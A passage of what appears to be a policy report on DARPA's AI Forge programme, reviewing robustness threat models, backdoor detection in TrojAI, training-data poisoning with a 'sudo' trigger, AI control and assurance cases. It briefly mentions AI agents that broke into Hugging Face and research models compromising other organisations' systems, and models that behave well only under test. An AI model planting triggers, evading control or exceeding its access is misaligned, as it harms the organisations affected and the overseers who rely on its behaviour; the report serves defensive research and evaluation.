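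The answer changes once a failure costs more than $240, because checking the 960 unflagged runs for $4,800 is then cheaper than accepting 20 failures. For an agent that can hit the wrong target or delete a hospital's records, the operator needs very high recall, and a tool that misses two failures in five cannot replace human checks. For an agent that drafts routine emails, false alarms are the bigger problem, because staff who receive too many will start ignoring them.

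Precision also depends on how often the agent fails. If the agent improves until only 5 runs in 1,000 fail, and the tool remains equally good at telling failures from successes, it would catch about 3 failures and still raise about 10 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 22%. A team that tests its tool on an unusually unreliable agent will therefore report higher precision than operators will get in practice. An attacker could do further damage by learning which failures the tool misses, a risk that robustness tests should cover.

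Neither figure accounts for timing. If half of the 30 correct warnings arrive after the agent has already sent the payment, the operator can prevent only 15 failures, and the useful recall is 30%. DARPA's question about acting early enough suggests counting only warnings that leave time to respond.

A high score would still not show that the tool's reasons are right. For each of the 30 correct warnings, researchers could remove the cause that the tool named and rerun the task. Some runs will succeed by luck, so they should also rerun each task with something unrelated removed instead. If 20 runs succeed without the named cause and 8 succeed without the unrelated item, the named causes account for only about 12 of the 30 failures. A manager who had asked only for precision and recall would not know that the tool predicts failures fairly well but is mediocre at explaining them.

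## Defining adversarial robustness in a research plan

DARPA's definition of adversarial robustness for AI Forge requires a system to withstand "a thinking adversary" but does not specify the adversary. Test results depend on that choice, because almost any system can withstand a weak enough attacker and no system can withstand an attacker who is free to replace it. To compare two teams' results, a programme manager therefore has to fix what the attacker knows, wants and may change, and how the tester will score success.

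### Threat models

Security researchers call the assumptions about the attacker a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft of 9 November, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

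The assistant that pays refunds for an online shop could face two very different attackers:

| | Dishonest customer | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Only the assistant's replies | The model behind the assistant, which anyone can download |
| May change | Her own messages and photographs | The same, plus web pages that later become training data |
| Wants | One refund she is not owed | As much money as possible before anyone notices |
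| Attempts | 5 | 5,000 |
| Score | Share of customers who succeed | Money lost before the shop stops the attack |

Suppose a doctored receipt fools the assistant once in 1,000 attempts. The customer has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding in her five tries. The gang has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, and more than 99% in 5,000. Its real chances are higher, because this calculation assumes that the gang learns nothing from its failures. Reporting only the success rate per attempt would make the assistant look equally safe against both.

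A robustness result can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Researchers call an attack *white-box* if the attacker can examine the model's weights, and *black-box* if the attacker sees only its answers. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, and this is usually the safer assumption for AI models too, because details leak and many companies build on the same few models.

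### Measured scores and proven bounds

The usual score is *accuracy under attack*, the share of test inputs that the system still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the agreed limits. In symbols,

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

where *f* is the model, *xᵢ* is one of the *n* test inputs, *yᵢ* is its correct answer and *S(xᵢ)* is the set of altered versions that the threat model allows. The term in brackets counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Taking the minimum means that a single successful alteration is enough for the attacker to win on that input.

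Testers cannot try every permitted alteration, so they can only measure accuracy against the attacks they know. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might lower the figure. A mathematical proof that no permitted alteration can change an answer gives a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 unaltered images right, still gets 600 of them right under every attack the testers try, and is proven to get 380 right under any permitted alteration. Its true accuracy under attack is between 38% and 60%.

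The measured upper bound on robustness can be far too high if the defenders choose the attacks. Attacks designed for a particular defence have defeated most published defences. A programme should therefore pay a separate team to break each defence, give that team full details of the defence and enough computing power, and publish the score only after the team has tried. If a defence keeps a high score for a year and loses it the first time an outsider tests it, the score was high because the programme's own attacks were too weak.

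### How a proven bound works

A well-known way to prove a floor for image classifiers is randomized smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version of the proof in 2019. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, shifting every pixel value by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and take the most common answer as the system's answer.
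3. Estimate *pA*, the probability of that answer under noise, and *pB*, the probability of the runner-up. A cautious tester uses a low estimate for *pA* and a high one for *pB*.
4. Calculate the radius *R* within which no change to the original image can alter the system's answer:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

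The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. Most noisy copies of the changed image could also have come from the original, so the votes cannot change much.

The radius is a distance, calculated by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spread a change of 1.16 evenly could alter each value by only 0.003, which is less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee, as is the much larger change made by a sticker on a stop sign.

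More noise does not always increase the radius. If raising σ to 1 lowers *pA* to 0.80 and raises *pB* to 0.20, the radius shrinks to 0.84. Proofs also take computation. To be 99.9% confident that *pA* is at least 0.99, a tester needs about 690 noisy copies that all get the same answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and his colleagues could prove that the classifier's answers stayed correct within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images.

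These bounds are not enough to guarantee that a language model will resist attack. Text has no equivalent of a slight change in brightness, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole page may leave its meaning intact. Researchers have proved bounds for changes to a limited number of words, but an attacker can write any message and has no reason to keep it close to an innocent one.

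The formula also needs a fixed list of answers so that the system can count votes, but an AI agent writes free text and takes many steps, and two differently worded replies may be equally safe. Running a frontier model 690 times for every reply would also be very expensive. Even inside the radius, the theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

A research team could still prove a guarantee for one narrow step, such as the assistant's final choice between paying and refusing. Guarantees for a whole system, such as a spending limit that the assistant cannot exceed, usually come from the software around the model, so they belong under control and assurance.

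### GARD

DARPA's main earlier programme on defences was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). When DARPA (2019) announced it, most defences worked only against specific attacks their designers had chosen in advance. DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable. As an example of an attack, the announcement gave an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software reads as a 45 mph speed limit.

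In the solicitation, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, the agency planned several awards in one technical area and a single award in another. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team, which had a four-year, multimillion-dollar project. According to the programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google produced four public resources:

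- **Armory** is a platform on which researchers test defences against known attacks in set scenarios. DARPA (2021) explained that they can also alter the scenarios, to check that a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a software library for attacking and defending models. It covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, and the theft of models or information about their training data. Other researchers had started it before GARD, and the programme paid to develop it further.
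- **APRICOT** is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to fool systems that detect objects.
- **Google's self-study materials** include weak defences, which DARPA calls "test dummies", on which researchers can practise.

All four help people test defences, and none is itself a broad defence. Matt Turek, who had earlier managed DARPA's Explainable AI programme, told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA planned to end GARD in the 2024 fiscal year. Turek's claim about the defences is hard to check, because even the best available defence can fail against an attacker who studies it. In June 2026, DARPA was again asking universities for defences against adaptive attackers and for credible benchmarks, which suggests that GARD had solved neither problem.

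GARD's experience supports funding shared test tools early, because researchers can use them whether or not the defences work. But a platform of known attacks goes out of date. If researchers keep publishing good scores on it while newer attacks succeed elsewhere, the programme needs to pay someone to maintain it.

### TrojAI

In TrojAI, IARPA set the narrower task of finding hidden triggers in finished models. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to a model's training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model behaves normally except on stop signs with a yellow square, which it classifies as speed limit signs.

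In this task's threat model, the attacker could tamper with a model's training data or weights, and the defender had only the finished model and no control over its training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that many organisations are in the defender's position because they use models from outside suppliers or public collections.

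IARPA published the solicitation in May 2019, and work began in 2020. Four teams built detectors, and NIST led the testing with three other laboratories. Each round worked in the same way:

1. NIST trained a large set of models, some clean and some with hidden triggers. It published some of them so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret.
2. A team packaged its detector as software that could run without supervision, and sent it to NIST.
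3. NIST ran the detector on the secret models, on isolated virtual machines with no internet connection.
4. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard, which teams outside the programme could also enter.

NIST withheld the test models from the teams, although sharing them would have been simpler, so that researchers could not inspect them by hand. As a result, the teams spent time turning research code into reliable software.

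The score was the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection. The programme added large language models after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023.

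Two detection methods came out of this. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but became much less effective as models grew. *Trigger inversion* reconstructs the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It requires more computation, and Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. Both methods had trouble outside the conditions their designers had tuned them for. Moving a detector from images to text took a lot of extra work, and some detectors gave different results when NIST changed ordinary training settings such as the learning rate.

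A side experiment produced the most useful result for anyone writing a threat model. For one language-model round, NIST had accepted a poisoned model into the official test only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores on that test, on 12 models with weaker triggers. In the worst case, the score dropped to about 0.5. An earlier experiment with question-answering models had found a median drop of less than 0.05, and 12 models is a small sample. Even so, the 95% rule had set a minimum success rate for triggers, which a real attacker doesn't have to meet. An attacker who can try a trigger hundreds of times, like the gang in the refund example, doesn't need it to work every time.

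TrojAI also found that clean models can develop weaknesses that behave like planted triggers, for example by associating cows with grass. These caused false alarms, but an attacker might exploit them, so a test that counts only planted triggers misses part of the risk. In the second phase, from 2022, teams also tried to remove triggers from models. They could weaken a trigger while keeping most of a model's accuracy, but could not prove it was gone.

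TrojAI's lasting products are the public sets of clean and poisoned models, the open-source test software and many papers. Reese and colleagues wrote the report about their own programme, so their claim that it met its main objectives deserves some caution. They acknowledge that they had hoped for more participation from outside researchers, and that the programme did not cover AI agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about seven billion parameters. The report describes large language models as a "security crisis". Managers could move TrojAI from image classifiers to language models as the field changed, without ending the programme, because each round had its own models and rules.

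### SABER

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is about military equipment. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in simulations or tidy physical settings, so the risks to systems in battlefield use remain "largely unknown". DARPA wants SABER to produce a model red team, a group that plays the enemy, that can test self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft likely to enter service within one to three years.

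The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had focused too much on the model. An attacker can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the way the system processes its data. DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider several sensors on each vehicle, such as cameras and laser scanners. DARPA would also vary how much it told the team about the system to measure how much that knowledge helps an attacker, which few academic tests do.

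SABER has a single 24-month phase, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SIGNAL Media describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final stage to write up the methods. In the solicitation, DARPA asked only for ways to attack, so the programme will measure weaknesses but may not fix them. Its partners include the Pentagon's testing office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which are likely users of the red team.

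Proposals were due in May 2025. In February 2026, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began around the time of the first announcement, SABER would have reached the ground-vehicle exercises by late November 2026 and would finish in early 2028. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and it may keep the most useful ones secret, since a list of weaknesses in new military vehicles would also help an enemy.

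### Poisoned training data

The first robustness challenge in AI Forge's June 2026 list addresses TrojAI's subject at the training stage: how to train a safe model on data that may be poisoned. DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the whole internet, and warns that even a "trivially small, constant number" of manipulated files could create a hidden trigger.

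The warning matches a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. The researchers added documents containing the trigger word "sudo" to models' training data so the models would produce gibberish whenever the word appeared. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that about 250 documents were enough, and that the number hardly changed with model size.

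Earlier studies usually measured poison as a share of the training data. Reese and colleagues cite work in which corrupting 0.001% of the data was enough to make a model's outputs useless on command. Collecting more data makes an attack harder if attackers must poison a fixed share of it, but gives no protection if they need only a fixed number of documents. One person could write 250 documents in a few days.

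ExecutiveGov overgeneralises the finding to models of any size. The study covered models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, much smaller than today's frontier models, and tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Making a model leak secrets or write insecure code on command may take more poisoned data, and later training may remove some of the effect. A useful AI Forge project would repeat the experiment with larger models and more harmful behaviours, since the results determine how much a developer should spend on defence.

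In its guide, DARPA asks teams to specify when poisoned data enters, because an attacker might target initial training or a later stage. It suggests methods that limit how much any part of the data can influence the model, training that is less sensitive to poisoned data, and tests that reveal a trigger's effects even if nobody finds the poisoned files.

A developer could in principle prove a limit on the influence of poisoned files by dividing the data into separate portions, training one model on each and letting the models vote. Each poisoned file would affect only one model. But one corrupted model can cut the winner's lead by two votes, so withstanding 250 poisoned files would take a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models. This may be affordable for a small classifier but not for a frontier language model. Teams will probably have to rely on measured scores,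 which have the weaknesses that TrojAI's side experiment exposed.

### The other four challenges in the first list

The second challenge is to defend AI systems from opponents that probe them repeatedly and adapt. DARPA expects some of these opponents to be AI systems that make thousands of attempts per second. It wants teams to model an attacker's knowledge, aims and strategy across a long campaign, then build defences that recognise probing and respond in proportion to the risk. The goal is to make attacks harder without making the system too awkward to use, which is more realistic than trying to stop every attack. Teams should report the resources a successful attack requires alongside the share of honest users the defence turns away, because a refund assistant could block every attack by refusing everyone.

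DARPA wants protocols that keep a group of AI agents working when an attacker controls some of its members or their messages. Computer scientists proved decades ago that a group can reach reliable agreement despite *f* dishonest members if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members, so ten agents can tolerate three dishonest ones. That result is less reassuring for AI agents because they often run on copies of the same model, and an attack that works on one copy may work on all ten. DARPA's stated goal is a group that is "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure, which is too much to expect from a twelve-month project. A team could more reasonably measure how performance falls as the attacker takes over one agent, then two, then three, and repeat the test with agents built on different models.

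The fourth challenge concerns continual learning, in which a system updates itself directly from incoming data. DARPA holds that the benefits of continual learning in a fast-changing conflict outweigh the risks. Teams would have to distinguish real changes in conditions from an attacker's false data, remove what the model learned from malicious data without retraining the whole model, and prevent slow corruption. The research ought to test DARPA's assumption about the benefits, because TrojAI's teams could not be sure of removing a trigger even from a model that had stopped learning. Each project should compare its system with one that engineers retrain every week and check before use. If the weekly system does nearly as well under attack, it is the better choice for most purposes.

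The last challenge is credible benchmarking. DARPA asks for agreed categories of attack, common measures of performance against adaptive attackers, and tests with realistic threat models that officials can use when deciding whether to approve a system. Hamin's draft could supply some of the vocabulary, and GARD's Armory and TrojAI's secret models offer working examples. The other four challenges depend on this one, because AI Forge has no common test for its projects. A programme manager could fill that gap by paying for the benchmark a cycle earlier, or by giving the job to a separate evaluator, as IARPA did. CAISI might suit that role because it already tests models' security.

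### The two challenges that replaced them

By late August, DARPA had reduced the five challenges to two, which GovSignals lists as "Preserve Mission Integrity Against Adaptive Adversaries" and "Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption". The first closely resembles the earlier challenge on adaptive attackers. In the second, DARPA now also asks whether operators can restore secure operations after a successful attack. Poisoned data, multi-agent systems and continual learning no longer have their own headings, although a team could probably propose work on any of them under one of the two. Benchmarking no longer has one either, perhaps because DARPA added a separate field for assurance.

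Emphasising recovery is sensible because defences fail so often, but it requires a different score. Suppose attackers break into system A once in 100 attempts, and restoring it takes ten days. They break into system B three times in 100, but restoring it takes four hours each time. Over 100 attempts, A is out of action for ten days and B for twelve hours. A would score higher on accuracy under attack, but most commanders would prefer B, provided that the attackers could not do serious damage before anyone noticed them. Teams should therefore also report how long an attack goes undetected and how much damage it does in that time. If a team restores its system quickly only because its own staff launched the attack and knew what to repair, it has not shown that an operator could do the same.

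## Adding control and assurance to the plan

An AI system can do something its owner never wanted even if nobody attacks it and researchers can fully explain it. For example, nobody was attacking the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The White House therefore had good reason to name "AI control systems" alongside interpretability and robustness in the Action Plan.

DARPA wants control research mainly because of two kinds of mistake about intent. In *goal misspecification*, the designers reward the wrong thing, such as high customer ratings for the online shop's refund assistant. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns something that works in training but fails in a new situation. An assistant trained only on honest customers may have learned to pay anyone who asks. DARPA adds that models increasingly act on live outside information, which can make their behaviour unpredictable. Marge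 criticises commercial AI more bluntly in his slides: "Brittle safety filters fail under stress".

### Two meanings of control

DARPA's AI Forge defines control broadly, as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". In late 2023 researchers at Redwood Research set out the narrower meaning that many safety researchers use. They suppose that a capable model is deliberately working against the people who run it, and ask whether the safeguards around it would still prevent serious harm. They treat giving the model the right aims as a separate field, called alignment, whereas DARPA's definition covers both.

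Suppose two teams work on the refund assistant, which must not pay more than $50 without approval. Team A retrains the assistant, so it breaks the limit once in 10,000 requests instead of once in 100. Team B leaves the assistant alone and puts the limit in the payment software. Both teams have improved control by DARPA's definition, but only Team B has improved it in the narrower sense. Team A measured an assistant that was presumably behaving normally, and one that behaved well only during tests would have got the same score. But Team B's assistant could refuse every honest customer and still stay within the limit.

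A government plan needs both kinds of work, but they need different tests. Team A should show that the assistant does what the owner wants in situations unlike its training. Team B should let independent testers assume the worst about the assistant and measure how much harm it could still do. If a solicitation asks only for "control", officials may take a good result on Team A's kind of test as a guarantee against a model that misbehaves on purpose. A report that calls a system "controlled" without stating the assumptions made about the model would be a sign of this confusion.

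The broader definition has not put off people interested in alignment. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

### AI Forge's control challenges

The June 2026 list had five control challenges:

1. **Steerability.** Models should recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high.
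2. **Provenance.** An operator should have a verifiable record of where each part of a system came from, which parts other AI systems wrote, and what has changed since the last version.
3. **Sandboxing.** The software around an agent should limit its actions, permissions and access to information.
4. **Intervention during use.** Operators should be able to correct or pause an agent that departs from their intentions, without disrupting the operation.
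5. **Predictive evaluation.** Test results should predict how an agent will perform in real use.

Steerability is close to alignment. Sandboxing is closest to the narrower meaning of control, because DARPA tells teams to assume the agent may not be trustworthy. Evaluation supports the other four. DARPA thinks today's fixed benchmarks predict real performance poorly, partly because capable agents can learn to recognise a test. It wants tests that change conditions while the agent is working and that estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance.

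By late August DARPA had reduced the five to three, which GovSignals lists as "Enforce Authorized Bounds", "Verify Steerability as Objectives and Conditions Change" and "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". The overall question is now whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents". This wording is closer to the safety researchers' meaning than "reliably execute human intent", because authority matters most when the agent would otherwise do something else.

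In June, autonomous research was only an example under sandboxing. It may have been promoted because AI companies have so quickly begun to use their own models in research. Marge's August slides label two models released in February 2026 "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI helps to build better AI. The label overstates their autonomy, since people still directed the work, but a system that designs its successor could also alter the limits people placed on it.

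### What an assurance case contains

Control measures give an operator reasons to trust a system, and an assurance case sets those reasons out so that someone else can check them. It has three parts: a claim about the system in a particular use, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. For the refund assistant, a short case might run as follows:

- The claim is that the assistant will wrongly pay out no more than about $500 in an average month.
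- The evidence is that testers sent it 3,000 requests, some with doctored receipts, and it wrongly paid none. The payment software also rejects any refund above $50, and the shop receives 10,000 requests a month.
- The argument is that no errors in 3,000 independent tests gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. That means at most about 10 wrong refunds a month, each of no more than $50.

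Writing the argument down lets critics see where it is weak. Here the weak point is the assumption that the test requests resemble real ones. That assumption fails if a criminal gang studies the assistant and sends it only the requests most likely to succeed. The shop could respond by paying a separate team to attack the assistant, or by lowering the limit. A tested explanation of how the assistant reads receipts could also serve as evidence.

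Assurance cases grew out of the safety cases that operators of dangerous equipment write. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, so they had not looked hard enough for reasons to doubt it. If an agency approves every assurance case it receives, its reviewers may be making the same mistake.

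Outsiders also need access to the evidence. The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what happened. Without such access, a university team can design a format for assurance cases but cannot complete one for a frontier model.

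### Why assurance became a fourth heading

DARPA does not appear to have explained why it added assurance to the second list, but the first list suggests a reason. In June, DARPA had put the evaluation of AI-made science under interpretability, evaluation for "mission assurance" under control, and credible benchmarks under robustness. All three concern the evidence behind a decision. An official who has to approve a system needs a single judgement, and three separate groups of researchers would each have supplied only part of it. Assurance was already an aim in June, when DARPA ended its guide by calling for "a robust ecosystem for AI assurance". On 24 October, DARPA still named only the original three fields on its programme page.

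The new heading has two challenges. One continues the June challenge of checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than people do. The organisers of the NeurIPS workshop on this problem note that the truth may be "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable". Mathematics is the easiest case because software can check every step of a formal proof, while a proposed drug still needs laboratory work.

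In June DARPA suggested structured advice from experts, AI tools that help people evaluate results, and automated judges. It also asked for ways to test whether the judges are reliable. One test is to use questions that experts can already answer. Physics students could assess 200 scientific claims with an AI tool's help, and specialists could then mark their assessments. If the students did nearly as well as the specialists, that would be some reason to trust specialists who use the same tool on claims beyond their knowledge. This inference gets weaker as the AI gets further ahead of the people using it. A judge built on the same model as the system it assesses may also share that system's blind spots. If so, approval rates would rise, but the share of results that other laboratories can repeat would not.

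The other challenge is keeping trust in a system justified as conditions change. If the supplier updates the model behind the refund assistant, the 3,000 tests were run on a version the shop no longer uses, though the $50 limit still holds because the payment software has not changed. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, argues that testing should be "a continuous, lifecycle process rather than a one-time event". It also calls for several layers of protection, including internal review committees and technical controls.

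Continuous testing is sensible but can be slow. If the shop needs six weeks to repeat its tests and the supplier updates the model every month, the evidence will always be out of date. A useful AI Forge project would work out which changes invalidate which evidence, so that operators repeat only the necessary tests. An agency has failed to keep up if its approvals name a model version no longer in use.

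### AI Quantified

Testing can only sample a system's behaviour, so DARPA has also funded research that seeks guarantees from mathematics or logic. It has funded such research on ordinary software for more than a decade. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day Presentation* (2024) lists eight programmes on secure software, among them High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, in which researchers proved that important parts of a drone's software met their specifications. But a proof requires an exact specification, which nobody can write for an instruction such as "pay the refunds that customers deserve".

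In AI Quantified (AIQ), which DARPA announced in June 2024, researchers try to predict how well a generative AI model will perform in situations where nobody has tested it. The hypothesis is that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee those predictions. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the solicitation, divides the problem into three levels:

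| Level | What researchers try to predict | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | Results on questions close to those already tested | Prediction within 5% of the test result |
| Classes of problems | Results on a whole type of task, or on several types combined | Correct predictions of the model's responses |
| Natural classes | Which model design suits a type of task | Choosing the model that performs best |

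For the third level, a team might have to predict whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning.

The work has two technical areas. Mathematicians, statistical theorists and computer scientists derive the results, and evaluation specialists test them at scale. No organisation can work in both, so no team assesses its own predictions.

The solicitation criticises current evaluation for using poor measures, and cites research suggesting that the sudden appearance of some abilities in larger models may be a product of how tests are scored. For example, a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit arithmetic answer might improve steadily from 50% to 90%. If the test gives credit only when all five digits are right, the model's score rises from about 3% to 59%, which looks like a sudden leap. Users who need whole answers would still see a sudden improvement, but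 better scoring would make it easier to predict.

AIQ's 5% target is a useful discipline, but it requires large tests. Even if a team knew that a model's true success rate was 80%, chance alone would put the result of a 100-question test outside the 5% margin about a third of the time. With 400 questions, that would happen about one time in twenty.

The target is also loose where failures are rare. If a model succeeds 99% of the time, a prediction of just over 94% still passes, although it implies nearly six times as many failures. AIQ could therefore meet its first-level target and still be of little use to an official deciding whether to approve a system that must almost never fail.

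DARPA planned two 18-month phases and told applicants to budget for a start in January 2025. On that schedule, the first phase ended in July 2026 and the second will run until early 2028. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced the company's $3.7 million contract to lead testing and build a software toolkit called MAGNET. The evaluation at the end of the first phase should give the first good evidence on DARPA's hypothesis.

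Results from AIQ may not carry over to frontier models. DARPA chose openly available models for the tests, including Llama and Phi-2, which is tiny by current standards. Some of the proposed mathematics calculates a limit on how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. For large networks, such limits are often so loose that they rule out almost nothing. Calculating many of them also requires the model's weights, which frontier AI companies seldom share. Agents add a further difficulty because a small error in predicting each step can grow into a large one over hundreds of steps.

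### ANSR and CLARA

In two other programmes, DARPA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which works by logical proof. One of them, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), began in 2022. According to the news site MeriTalk, DARPA judged that machine learning copes with messy data but lacks transparency and robustness, while rule-based systems can give assurance but cope badly with real-world uncertainty.

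DARPA wanted ANSR's researchers to deeply integrate machine learning with symbolic reasoning, and to develop ways to gather evidence on whether the combination is trustworthy. For the demonstration, a fully autonomous system would map a busy city, identify friendly, hostile and neutral groups, and mark dangerous areas and safe corridors. A programme of the usual length would be near its end by late 2026, so the outcome of this demonstration is the result to look for.

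The newer programme, CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), offers up to $2 million for each team. Companies usually attach reasoning tools to a language model, but DARPA officials think this gives weak assurance, Daigle reported. They want CLARA's systems to support their conclusions with logical proofs. One group of teams develops the theory and algorithms, and another builds a software library for combining components. The code will be open source. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* adds that the systems should adapt to new data with little extra training. Proposals were due by 10 April 2026, so any teams DARPA has chosen have had at most a few months to work.

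Both programmes can use proofs to check a system's reasoning, but better logic cannot ensure that the system reads the evidence correctly, so that part still needs ordinary testing. Suppose a refund rule requires that the customer bought the item within 30 days and has sent it back. Software can prove that the rule leads to the right decision if both facts are true, but a neural network has to read the date on the receipt and recognise the returned item in a photograph. If it gets the date right 98% of the time and the item right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get both right only about 95% of the time.

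Reasoning over many facts can also take too much computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion. Good software avoids checking most of them, but hard cases remain. DARPA acknowledges that earlier hybrid systems have not overcome such limits. A frontier model handles so many subjects that nobody could write rules for all of them, so these methods will probably suit narrow military tasks sooner than general assistants.

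DARPA's criticism of the companies' approach is also too broad. When a language model writes a mathematical proof and separate software checks it, the result can be trusted no matter how unreliable the model is. Tighter integration is worthwhile mainly when no outside checker exists, for example when a drone has to decide whether a vehicle is hostile. CLARA's teams should therefore compare their systems with a language model that uses a separate checker, on the same tasks and with the same amount of computing. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which also looks for mathematical guarantees, needs a similar comparison.

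## Dividing the work between DARPA, NSF and CAISI

The White House asked DARPA to lead the Action Plan's research with CAISI and NSF, but left the three agencies to decide who would do what. Their work overlaps most in testing. In several AI Forge challenges, universities are asked to invent better ways to evaluate AI systems, and evaluating them is CAISI's main job.

### What each agency can do that the others cannot

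CAISI can examine models before their public release under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed such agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

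Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A released model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so a tester mostly learns how well it refuses. A version without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after bypassing them. University teams rarely get such versions.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who comment on its evaluations. CAISI's tests can influence what the government buys, because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the main civilian purchasing agency, evaluate models for federal use.

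DARPA has the money and contracting staff to hire outside teams quickly, which CAISI could do only on a small scale. DARPA also has military partners. In his slides on AI Forge, Marge says the forum would offer its research teams data from real operations and examples of military uses. But DARPA's programmes end after a few years, so it is badly placed to maintain a benchmark for a decade.

NSF has the closest ties to universities and does the most to train people. In July 2026 it made the first awards in a scholarship programme that combines AI and cybersecurity, as MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* reported. Students must afterwards work in government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. Nine of the 14 winning colleges and universities are on AI Forge's list of participants, so the programme could eventually supply CAISI with staff who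 know the research.

NSF is also setting up regional hubs with state and local governments to give researchers more computing power. The hubs will help teams that study openly released models, but they can't provide access to companies' unreleased models.

### CAISI's part in AI Forge

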